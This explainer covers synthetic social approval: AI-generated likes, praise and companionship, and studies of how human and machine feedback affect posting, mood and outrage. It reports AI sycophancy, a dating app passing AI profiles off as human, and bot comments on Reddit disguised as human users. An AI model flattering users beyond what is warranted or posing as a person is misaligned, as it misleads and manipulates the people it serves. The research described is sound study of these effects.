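# Synthetic social approval and how AI-generated feedback changes behaviour

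## What synthetic social approval is

Synthetic social approval is praise, agreement, affection or friendly attention that a person receives from a machine. Chatbots have made it common. Someone who once waited for friends to like a post, or to take their side in a quarrel, can now get a warm reply from software within seconds. Researchers have begun to measure how these replies affect people's beliefs, self-image, attachments and habits.

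The app SocialAI, which looks like X or Threads, is an unusually pure case because every follower is a bot. Michael Sayman, a developer who had worked at Facebook, Google and Roblox, released it in 2024. Users pick which kinds of bot to have, and the choices in Axios' *Your own private bot-world* (2024) include supporters, fans, trolls, haters and "doomers". In the App Store's *SocialAI* listing, Sayman's company offers "infinite replies from millions of AI followers" and warns that the app has no real users and that nobody else sees the posts.

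*Bizarre New AI App Simulates If You Were Famous*, by the technology journalist Landymore, quotes two bot replies to a user's post that a hot dog is a sandwich. A cheerful bot called it a "delightful conundrum" and added a heart. A pessimist bot predicted mouldy bread and disappointment, but also agreed that a hot dog is a sandwich. The reviewer in PC Gamer's *I've tried the new deliberately anti-social AI-only social media app* chose five types of follower, got replies in groups of five, and concluded that "Even critics and cynics are yes men." Sayman rejects the idea that users come for flattery, and told Axios that most of them choose the debater, the contrarian and the realist over the fans. Axios published no figures to support this, and a debater bot that always replies still gives the user attention.

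SocialAI stayed small, with 353 App Store ratings. A similar product, Status, has 144,000. Its maker, WishRoll, turned the idea into a game in which the player invents a persona, wins fictional characters as followers, and becomes famous or gets "cancelled". In PocketGamer.biz's *How Status created a million user AI social simulation in a month*, a member of WishRoll's six-person team describes the users as teenagers who present an idealised version of themselves. WishRoll sells 50 actions a day for $6.99, according to the App Store's *status* listing.

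### The definition and three questions

An approval signal is anything that conveys to a person that another party values them, their actions or their views. Examples include likes, praise, agreement and declarations of love. The signal need not be sincere, so a flatterer's compliment counts even if the flatterer does not admire the listener.

More exactly, synthetic social approval is an approval signal that a machine generates without any person judging the recipient. The people who build a chatbot do make judgements, such as deciding how a fan should sound and rating sample replies during training, but none of them read the post about the hot dog. The definition leaves open whether the machine itself judges anything. A chatbot's reply does depend on what the user wrote, but whether the process behind it counts as judgement is a separate dispute.

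Three questions sort the cases:

- Does a person's judgement of the recipient stand behind the signal?
- Does the signal depend on what the recipient did?
- Does the recipient know where the signal came from?

The answer to the question about judgement and the fact that a machine made the signal determine whether approval is synthetic. Dependence and knowledge don't change whether it is synthetic, but they may change how the approval affects a person.

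Synthetic approval does not always depend on what the user writes. The Verge posted "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use to fill a page, to SocialAI, and according to Landymore the bots answered with thoughts on how art brings people together. Reward learning means adjusting behaviour according to how much reward earlier behaviour brought. It needs the reward to vary, so praise that arrives whatever a user writes cannot teach the user what to write next. Such praise might still lift a bad mood or make the app pleasant to open again.

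Users' knowledge of the source varies just as widely. SocialAI's users know that their followers are bots. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026) describes the opposite case. The AI company Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but three in four profiles were AI, and it hired real people mainly for video calls. A user of such an app would take a flirtatious message as a sign of a stranger's interest. Only experiments can show whether the same message has less effect on someone who knows that a machine wrote it.

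### Hard cases

A musician pays for 5,000 likes on a new song. The likes are synthetic if automated accounts supply them. If the seller instead pays people to click, the likes are fake human approval, because no machine generated them and the clickers may never have heard the song. The distinction matters because people sold approval long before chatbots existed. Bought likes also complicate the question of whether people know where approval comes from, since the musician knows and the listeners who see the total do not.

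If a friend who is pleased about someone's new job asks a chatbot to write the congratulations, the wording is synthetic but the approval is real, as with a printed greeting card. If the friend instead sets up software to congratulate everybody automatically, the message no longer reflects any judgement of this person, and it counts as synthetic social approval. Other cases fall in between, because judgement comes in degrees. 404 Media's *AI-Powered Social Media Manipulation App Promises to 'Shape Reality'* describes a prototype app whose makers want to summon real supporters of a cause to copy and paste AI-written talking points on social media. A campaigner who received these replies would hear from people who do favour the cause but may not have thought about the campaigner's own post, so the replies would involve very little judgement.

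Social media companies use feed algorithms to rank posts and decide who sees them. A post shown to 10,000 people will usually collect more likes than one shown to 100. Each like is still a person's response, so the approval is human. But the total reflects the ranking as well as the audience's opinion, and a user who sees only the total cannot separate the two. Sayman told Axios of feeling "tremendous pressure" on ordinary social media to get likes and to be whatever the site's algorithm favored.

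When a pupil solves an equation and a tutor program responds "well done", the praise is synthetic because no person looked at the pupil's work. A teacher may have set the standard that the program applies, but the teacher judged a kind of answer and never considered this pupil. The praise is also deserved, and the program would not have given it for a wrong answer. Synthetic approval can therefore be accurate, unlike sycophancy, which is agreement, flattery or validation from an AI system beyond what the facts or the user's conduct warrant.

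*A companion character's affection.* A companion app mainly offers an ongoing friendship, romance or other relationship with an AI character. When the character writes "I missed you", the approval is synthetic because no person missed the user. The wording responds to the user, but the affection is more or less guaranteed because the product is designed to provide it.

What the user knows is less clear in this last case, because a person can know that a character is software and still believe that it cares. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and 36% agreed that AI "cares about my well-being". One respondent wrote that AI does not care but is "good at making me feel like it does". Most of these people use general chatbots (83% had used ChatGPT and 8% the companion app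 Character.AI), so the share could be quite different among devoted users of companion apps.

### Why the supply has no practical limit

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary written or spoken language. Current chatbots run on large language models. Developers first train these models on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to give replies that people rate highly. The model generates each reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the conversation so far. A developer can make the same model act as a fan, a cynic or a romantic partner by giving it a few lines of written instructions.

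Human approval is scarce because attention is scarce. A friend has to read the message, think about it and find something to say, and may be asleep, busy or of another opinion. A chatbot's reply takes a small amount of computing time. The company can run many copies of the model at once, and the thousandth compliment of the day takes no more effort than the first. Even a single developer can produce approval on a large scale. Sayman was the only developer of SocialAI when it launched, and he could give users a huge simulated audience because the app used models from OpenAI and a few others through an API, which lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get a reply. The supply of approval is therefore no longer limited by the number of people willing to be kind. Computing is not quite free, though, and a company can still ration replies or charge for them, as WishRoll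 does with actions in Status.

### How many people turn to AI for support

Far more people get synthetic approval from ordinary chatbots, while asking for advice or talking about a bad day, than from apps like SocialAI, which few people use. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share using them for support or advice was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

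Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count more kinds of use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users", but this included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices. That is about 10% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure.

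Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of 2,028 adults in Britain had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly. The 33% figure may well be too high for the country as a whole, because "social interaction" is a broad phrase and the participants had signed up for a month of conversations with an AI.

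### How researchers measure the effects

Surveys show who uses chatbots and what users think of them, but they are much weaker evidence of how chatbots affect people. If a survey found that heavy users of companion apps were lonelier than other people, that correlation would not show why. The apps might make people lonely, lonely people might seek out the apps, or something else, such as an illness that keeps a person at home, might lead to both.

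A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random. Kirk and colleagues built five versions of one chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and designed to seek a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to one. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, in loneliness and everything else. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the version of the chatbot is the likely cause.

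Researchers can still fool themselves by measuring twenty things and reporting only the two that came out well. Preregistration guards against this by having them record, before collecting data, what they will measure, how many people they will recruit and how they will analyse the results. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) preregistered five studies for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They marked one measure, satisfaction with real-world social contact, as exploratory, so a result on it deserves a little more caution than one that tests a prediction made in advance.

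Studies often report results as percentages, and "percent" and "percentage points" mean different things when comparing them. In Pew's data, 10% of all adults and 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The younger group's figure is 10 percentage points higher, but 100 percent higher because it is double.

Researchers express the uncertainty in a figure from a sample as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. A poll's margin of error is half the width of this range. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a margin of 3.68 points, so the 38% who sought personal advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 42%.

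Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score their chatbot from 0 to 100. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. The interval, from 5.35 to 9.45, excludes zero, so a true difference of zero is hard to believe. On helpfulness, the gap was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. This interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference or a small one in either direction.

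Different studies use different scales, and Cohen's d puts their results in a common unit. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread around the average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who talked with a neutral one. The gap of 0.19 corresponds to an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group would be more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic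 group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. One person would hardly notice this difference, but the combined effect across millions of users could be large.

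## How likes from people shape posting

Much of what researchers know about online approval comes from studying the likes that people give each other. The usual claim is that likes work as a reward, so people post more when their earlier posts got more likes. Popular accounts compare social media to a Skinner box, a cage in which a rat presses a lever to get food.

Brain imaging gives the comparison some support. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, cite studies in which the brain handled likes in much the same way as food or money. *The Developing Brain in the Digital Era*, a review of research on adolescents and screens, describes one such study, in which 34 adolescents looked at Instagram photos in a scanner, including 40 from their own profiles. The researchers made up the number of likes on the photos and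 told the adolescents that earlier participants had given them. Researchers have to study posting itself to find out whether likes make people post more, because a response in a scanner doesn't show that.

### A model of when to post

Lindström and colleagues adapted a theory of how fast animals press a lever. Animals press faster when rewards come at a higher rate because, according to the theory, they would miss more rewards by waiting. A social media user faces a similar trade-off. Posting again soon takes the effort of taking and uploading another photo, but waiting means missing likes that the user could have had in the meantime.

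The model compares the likes on each post with these two costs:

$$\delta = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\,\tau$$

Here $R$ is the number of likes on the post, $\tau$ is the gap between posts, and $C$ is how averse this user is to the effort of posting. $\bar{R}$ is the user's running estimate of the average reward rate. The result, $\delta$, is a prediction error, which is positive when a post did better than the user's reference level and negative when it did worse.

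For a given $C$ and $\bar{R}$, the best gap is the one that makes the total cost, $C/\tau + \bar{R}\tau$, as small as possible. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

$$\tau^{*} = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$$

Suppose that $C$ is 4 and that gaps are in days. The total cost of different gaps is then:

| Gap between posts | Effort + missed likes when $\bar{R}$ = 1 | Effort + missed likes when $\bar{R}$ = 4 |
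|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 1 day | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2 days | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 4 days | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 16 = 17 |

The best gap between posts is inversely proportional to the square root of the reward rate. When the reward rate rises from 1 to 4, the gap falls from two days to one, so four times the reward only doubles the rate of posting.

Nobody does this sum before posting a photo of lunch. In the model, users get closer to the best gap by trial and error, and two quantities change after every post:

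$$\bar{R}_{t+1} = \bar{R}_t + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

$$\text{Policy}_{t+1} = \text{Policy}_t + \alpha\,(\tau_t - \tau_{t-1})\,\delta_t$$

The learning rate, $\alpha$, is how strongly the user reacts to each prediction error. The policy is the user's current tendency to wait. The model draws each gap at random from a distribution whose average is $e^{\text{Policy} - \alpha\bar{R}}$, so the user in effect tries out different speeds. If a gap is shorter than the last one and the prediction error is positive, the policy falls and future gaps tend to shrink.

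Suppose a user has $C = 4$, $\bar{R} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The user waits three days before one post and two days before the next, which gets 10 likes. The prediction error for the second post is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The estimated reward rate rises from 1 to 1.3 and the policy falls by 0.3, which together shorten the average gap by about 27%. If the second post had got no likes, the prediction error would have been −4 and the average gap would have grown by about 23%.

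### Testing the model

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to over a million posts by 4,168 users on four platforms. About half of the users were on Instagram. The others were on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where people are less likely to post for money. The researchers compared the learning model with one in which each user has a fixed average gap between posts and likes make no difference. The learning model did better for about 70% of Instagram users and overall on each of the three forums.

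On Instagram, gaps between posts were about 18% shorter, or roughly eight hours, when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. Users varied a lot. The researchers sorted them into four groups by their fitted parameters, and one group hardly responded to likes. The model without learning fitted that group much better.

These results are correlations. Someone who becomes more enthusiastic about photography may post more often and also take better pictures, which attract more likes. Likes and posting would then rise together even if likes had no effect on posting. The comparison model is also easy to outperform, because it assumes a fixed gap between posts.

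The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 176 people, who could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute online session. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. The standard error was 4.4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%.

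This finding is causal because the researchers controlled the likes. But it is only indirect evidence about approval from people, since the likes appeared to come from other participants but were really random numbers, a form of synthetic social approval. The experiment shows that people post faster when they seem to have an appreciative audience. It doesn't show whether likes would have the same effect on people who knew a computer had produced them.

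### How large the effect is on real platforms

A 25-minute session with memes is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect in ordinary life. The best evidence of its size comes from a three-week experiment on 48.9 million Facebook users, which Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) analysed in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*. All three worked at Facebook while doing the research.

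Researchers couldn't order people to like their friends' posts on Facebook, so they made it easier to respond. Facebook randomly assigned each user a version of how their posts were displayed to friends. In some versions, an empty comment box was already open under the user's posts. In others, friends saw existing comments instead of a count. These changes raised the feedback users received by 0.2% to 1.3%. The extra feedback was the only difference users saw, so the researchers could attribute any change in their posting to it.

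Scaling up from these small nudges, Eckles and colleagues estimated that receiving 10% more feedback causes people to write 0.7% more posts and to give others 1.1% more likes and 1.1% more comments. The effect on posting is small, and the estimate doesn't separate the likes people receive from the comments. The effect also need not come from reward learning, because feedback may bring people back to Facebook more often, where they have more chances to post.

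The researchers also analysed the same users without using the random assignment. For posting and for giving feedback to others, the ordinary correlations were 317% to 498% larger than the experimental estimates, or roughly four to six times as large. That is a good reason to distrust the size of correlations between likes and posting elsewhere. In the Instagram data of Lindström and colleagues, each 1% rise in the estimated reward rate went with 0.34% shorter gaps between posts. The Facebook experiment implies about 0.07% more posts for each 1% of extra feedback, around a fifth as much. The two numbers measure somewhat different things on different platforms, but the difference is about what we would expect if most of the Instagram correlation were not causal.

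Evidence from Reddit also suggests a modest effect. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) studied 11 million posts over four months. It matched users whose posts had received many upvotes (Reddit's version of likes) or "gold" (an award that other users paid for) with similar users in the same communities whose posts had received neither, then compared how the two groups' behaviour changed. People who had received the feedback posted 2% more often per day. Their later posts also scored 57% higher, and moderators removed 2% fewer of them per day. Newcomers increased their posting more than established users did.

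Lambert and colleagues present these as causal effects, but the evidence for causation is weaker than in the Facebook experiment. Matching can only balance what the researchers measured. A user whose post does very well may have just worked out what the community enjoys, and would then have written better posts even without the upvotes. This worry applies more to the 57% rise in scores than to the 2% rise in posting, since a user can learn to write better without writing more.

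### The habit objection

Some people may keep posting regardless of the response they get. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, argue that rewards matter most when people start doing something or do it only occasionally. After many repetitions, a familiar cue is enough to trigger the behaviour. Someone who often posts from the couch when bored may come to do so automatically, without thinking about likes.

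Anderson and Wood analysed Instagram data of the kind Lindström and colleagues had used, and found that likes were associated with faster posting mainly among people who posted infrequently. They call this result preliminary, partly because they used frequent posting as a measure of habit, and frequent posters have short gaps between posts by definition. The data also didn't include when each like arrived, so some likes may have come after the next post.

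Anderson and Wood's next study avoided both problems. They followed people's posts on Facebook, recorded reactions as they came in, and asked participants how automatic posting felt. People with weak posting habits posted sooner after a well-received post. People with strong habits did not, though they still reported concern about others' reactions. Anderson and Wood also studied a 2007 redesign of Facebook that made users' posts more prominent. Occasional posters became more active after the change, but frequent posters did not, and the new features disrupted their posting. Nobody assigned people to have strong or weak habits, so other differences between the two groups could explain some of these results.

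Reward and habit can also work together. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting models combined past likes with the user's past posting rhythm. They outperformed models that used only one of the two, as well as the earlier model by Lindström and colleagues. One competing model let a user's posting rate drift gradually without specifying a cause, which makes it a harder test than a model with a fixed gap between posts.

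Turner and colleagues then tested a prediction of reward learning, that users post again sooner after a post gets more likes than expected from their recent posts. The real users did this, but simulated users whose posting followed only a habit or a drifting pace did not.

Frequent posters relied more on habit in this model, as Anderson and Wood would predict. But Turner and colleagues found no evidence that frequent posters had a lower learning rate for likes overall. Habit seems to weaken the effect of likes but probably doesn't remove it. If so, hiding or reducing likes would change the behaviour of the heaviest posters less than that of occasional ones, and changing the app's layout might affect heavy posters more.

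### Whether likes change what people say

Most of this research is about how often people post. It may matter more to society whether likes also change what people say, for instance by making them sound angrier. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, along with a wish to blame or punish someone. They trained a program to recognise it, then ran the program on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

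When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. The analysis accounted for how much each person tweeted and the feedback on their other tweets, so the increase isn't just people tweeting more of everything after a good day. The result is still a correlation, and a scandal that gets worse overnight could bring more likes for outrage one day and provoke more outrage the next. However, the result held up when the researchers allowed for events on particular days.

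They also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants made 30 choices between an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and after each choice they saw how many likes it had earned. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the trials went on. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes for half of the participants, and those people learned to choose neutral tweets. So people can learn to post either kind, but likes encourage outrage on real platforms because outraged posts tend to attract more of them.

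The experiments are causal evidence that feedback can change what people choose to post. But the researchers had given participants the goal of getting as many likes as possible, so they had an obvious reason to pay attention to likes. The experiments therefore don't show how hard people chase likes when nobody has asked them to. The 2% to 3% from Twitter suggests that most people don't chase them very hard from one day to the next.

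People also copy what they see around them. Before making their choices, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. If most of these were outraged, participants tended to pick an outraged tweet on the first trial, before they had received any likes, and the likes then changed their choices less. Similarly, in the Twitter data, feedback mattered less to users whose networks were politically extreme. Brady and colleagues studied what people posted, but didn't measure how angry anyone felt or whether posting outrage changed how people saw themselves.

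Feedback may also affect where people post. In *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, Das and Lavoie (2014) followed 1,696 Reddit users and found that they were more likely to return to communities where they had received more replies. This is another correlation, since people probably get more replies in communities that suit them. Das and Lavoie then simulated a small new community in which planted users gave out votes and comments for a limited time. In some runs the community kept growing after the planted users stopped, and in others it failed. Reddit itself started in a similar way, with fake posts from fake users.

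### Whether adolescents are more sensitive

Likes seem to affect adolescents' posting only slightly more than adults'. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted Lindström and colleagues' model to the Instagram posts of 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, but learning rates varied so much from person to person that Cohen's d was only 0.08. If learning rates followed a bell curve, about 53% of adolescents would be above the average adult.

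The model is also bad at measuring any one person's sensitivity. When the researchers simulated users with known learning rates and tried to recover those rates from the simulated posts, the correlation between the true and recovered values was 0.18. Averages can still be informative with thousands of people in each group, but the method is not suitable for identifying individual teenagers who are vulnerable. Turner and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on Twitter, where younger users relied a little less on habit and more on reward, though that association was also weak.

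Likes may matter more for adolescents' mood than for their posting. In an experiment by da Silva Pinho and colleagues, 92 adolescents and 102 adults posted memes for 14 minutes. The likes on each meme came from people who had rated it beforehand, so they reflected real opinions of the meme but not of the person who posted it. Participants first got 28 to 34 likes per post, and then only 6 to 18. After the drop, mood on a 100-point scale fell by about 6 points among adolescents and 3 among adults. The researchers found no sign that the drop affected posting speed differently in the two groups.

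Everyone had the generous half first, so boredom could explain part of the fall in mood, and teenagers may have got bored faster. The two age groups may also have differed in other ways.

If likes affect mood this much, hiding the counts might help. Instagram has let users do this since 2021, and da Silva Pinho and colleagues welcome the option. Their experiment doesn't test it, because it varied how many likes people got, not whether anyone could see them. Lambert and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether visible like counts on Instagram harm well-being at all. Users who can still check their totals privately also keep the reward, so hiding counts could reduce comparison with other people but have little effect on how often anyone posts.

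## Whether approval from machines has the same effect

Participants in Lindström and colleagues' meme experiment thought random numbers were other people's likes. Other researchers have studied approval from machines both when people mistake it for human approval and when they know its source. The first of these studies took place in the laboratory, and later ones on Reddit and Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X.

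### Flattery in the laboratory

The idea that people respond to praise from software is much older than chatbots. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people do a cooperative task with a computer that gave them feedback. One group got generic feedback, another got sincere praise, and a third got flattery, defined as praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance.

The flattered participants reported a better mood than the generic group, thought they had performed better, and rated both the computer and the interaction more highly. Sincere praise had similar effects.

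Fogg and Nass's experiment was small, with about 14 people per group, and relied on participants' own reports. It had no human flatterer, so Fogg and Nass compared their results with earlier psychological research to conclude that flattery from computers works like flattery from people.

Later experiments support the finding only in part. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The media equation and team formation*, describe a flattery experiment they ran with a colleague in 2004. Only people with a lot of computer experience reacted to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. They tended to believe the computer, felt better and judged its performance more favourably. Most people in an informal survey had expected experienced users to be less susceptible. Johnson and Gardner suggest that experienced users respond to human-like cues without thinking, though they admit the evidence is thin.

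Making a computer seem more human doesn't necessarily make its flattery more effective. In the trivia game used for *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), flattery had no stronger effect in a recorded human voice than in a synthetic one. In a related study, *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney reported that people are polite to computers, but when Leichtmann and Nitsch tested the same idea with robots in 2020, their data did not support it.

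Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by keeping the conversation the same and changing only what people believe about their partner. Johnson and Gardner review several such experiments, and in most of them people reacted to a supposed computer in the same way as to a supposed person, but less strongly. In one, participants found both partners equally funny and likeable, but they laughed more, made more sociable remarks and spent longer on the task when they thought the partner was human. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people also did more to build a relationship with a partner they believed to be human. These experiments predate modern chatbots, and none of them tested whether praise makes people come back and do more.

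### Comments that passed as human

*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) tested the effect of machine approval on Reddit, using a network of about a thousand bot accounts. A server monitored 12 communities, including ones for cat pictures and two-sentence horror stories, and randomly selected 2% of new posts. Half of the selected posts received three comments from the bots and half received six. An OpenAI model wrote the comments. Its prompt included the community's name, the post's title and up to the first hundred words of the post, with an instruction to write something short and positive. The accounts looked like those of ordinary users, and a filter removed any comment that mentioned language models.

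Srinivasan then tracked the posts of about 90,000 people. Over the following week, those who had received three comments wrote about 15% more posts than the control group and were more likely to post again. The average score of their posts didn't detectably change, although that estimate was imprecise. Receiving six comments had no effect on any of these measures.

Three comments worked and six did not, which is odd because the same system wrote both sets. When there were six, Reddit users downvoted the comments more often and the original posters replied to them less. Replies were also 61% more likely to contain "bot", "bots" or "ChatGPT", though such accusations were rare in both groups. Six cheerful comments from new accounts may have looked suspicious.

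Srinivasan therefore compared posts whose bot comments drew many downvotes with posts whose bot comments drew few. Within both the three-comment and the six-comment group, authors posted more after well-received comments than after badly received ones. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result, because Srinivasan looked for it after seeing the data and did not randomise the downvotes. A bad-tempered discussion could both attract downvotes and discourage the author from posting.

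The experiment was also smaller than planned. Srinivasan had hoped to treat 100,000 posts, but Reddit kept banning the bots, so they treated only 2% of 90,000 posts, or fewer than 2,000. Srinivasan had also planned to give some posts extra upvotes, but Reddit's defences against vote manipulation made that impossible. The 15% effect therefore comes from comments and may not apply to likes. Srinivasan also chose communities where a few extra comments would be believable and noticeable, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

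### A bot that users recognised

Weibo's CommentRobot replies to people's posts from an account whose name identifies it as a bot. Users can summon it by tagging it, but Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports that it answers only about 40% of the time because it may be busy with other users. Its early replies could be terrible. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) reports that it replied "Good good good" to a user who wrote of lying in the grave by the time anyone saw the post.

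*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2025) examined how a bot that comments on social media posts affected users when they first encountered it in January 2024. The data covered over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users. Posts with a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the study's journal. Relevant bot comments were better at attracting other users than irrelevant ones.

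The bot may have favoured posts that would have done well anyway. To address this, the researchers used several statistical methods and ran an online experiment with 348 active Weibo users, randomly varying whether a post had no comment, a comment from a person or a comment from the bot. Both kinds of comment increased engagement, and the difference between them was not significant. But with only about 116 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The participants were also onlookers, so the experiment didn't test how authors feel about approval from a bot.

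*Is Social Bot Socializing?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that bot comments had no significant effect on later posting by the users who received them. The abstract of the final version, *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, adds that the comments mainly led people to write more posts involving the bot. This could still be a kind of reinforcement, since someone who tags a bot and gets an answer has a reason to tag it again, but not necessarily to share more holiday photos.

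The extra likes and comments from other people should also have encouraged the Weibo users a little. But the Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues implies that 23% more feedback would raise posting by only about 1.6%, and the Weibo users got the extra feedback on a single post. An effect that small would be hard to detect in most studies.

Weibo also lets influencers use AI to answer their followers, with a label on each reply. *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* (Levitt, 2026) reports on a study of 225 influencers who turned this feature on. Followers who got an AI reply commented more on that influencer's later posts than followers who got no reply. The replies worked better when they were relevant, matched the influencer's style and didn't arrive instantly. It also helped that only about 5% of comments received one. Gao, who also worked on this study, thinks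 people still feel the influencer is involved. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and it doesn't show how AI replies compare with ones the influencer wrote. Still, it suggests that a label doesn't always remove a reply's appeal.

### Awards from apparent humans and bots

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these field experiments that varied the apparent source of approval for the recipients themselves. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave fairly inexperienced Reddit users awards, which are badges that appear under a post or comment and cost a dollar each in this study. The awards came either from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop."

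Each award came with a message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the post had won a lottery. Two apparent sources and four messages made eight treatments, and a control group received nothing. The 2,442 users were split across these nine groups, with 263 to 275 in each. The same automated procedure sent every award and nobody had judged the posts, so all the praise was synthetic, whichever source it appeared to come from.

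Award recipients were more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human than to the bot, and they replied to the human less often when the message mentioned a lottery. But none of the awards significantly increased how much people posted or commented over the next 12 hours. People who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer contributions and fewer words than the control group, and their tone was less positive.

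The lottery result may reflect a real negative effect, but another experiment is needed to confirm it. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the award had no effect, were 0.027 for the number of contributions and 0.009 for the number of words. Because the experiment compared eight awards with the control group, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one p-value would fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 by luck. A standard correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, which neither result meets. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected values.

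The absence of a positive effect is also uncertain. An earlier experiment by Burtch and colleagues found that anonymous awards made Reddit users post more, and its sample was three times as large and split between only two conditions. Lambert and colleagues describe how Reddit then removed awards in September 2023 and later brought them back. Oda and colleagues suspect that these changes made awards mean less to users.

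### Why the results differ

| Study | Apparent source | Form of approval | Recipients' later activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan | People | Three or six comments about the post | 15% more posts after three comments, no change after six |
| Gao and colleagues | Bot | A comment on the post | More posts involving the bot, but no overall increase |
| Oda and colleagues | A person or a bot | Badge with a stock message | No increase, possibly a decrease after the bot's lottery |

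Approval probably works better when people believe it comes from a person, as the laboratory experiments suggest, but that belief doesn't seem to be enough. It could explain the contrast between Srinivasan's three comments and CommentRobot and, if some authors became suspicious, why six comments failed. But awards from an apparent human didn't increase activity either. Oda and colleagues found some differences in activity between awards, but none between a human and a bot that had sent the same message.

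Relevance probably matters too. Srinivasan's comments responded to each post, whereas the awards used stock phrases such as "clear reasoning and logic", which give an author little sign that anyone has read the post. Oda and colleagues considered adding AI-written comments to the awards but dropped the idea because the comments GPT-4 produced were too generic and repetitive. Flattery in the laboratory improved people's mood without being relevant, but a better mood for a few minutes may not be enough to make someone write another post.

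Unlike a badge, a comment can also start a conversation, because the author can answer it and other people can join in. If bot comments attract human ones on Reddit, as they seem to on Weibo, some of Srinivasan's 15% could be a response to real people. The earlier success of anonymous awards suggests that a badge can sometimes work without conversation, at least if users value it.

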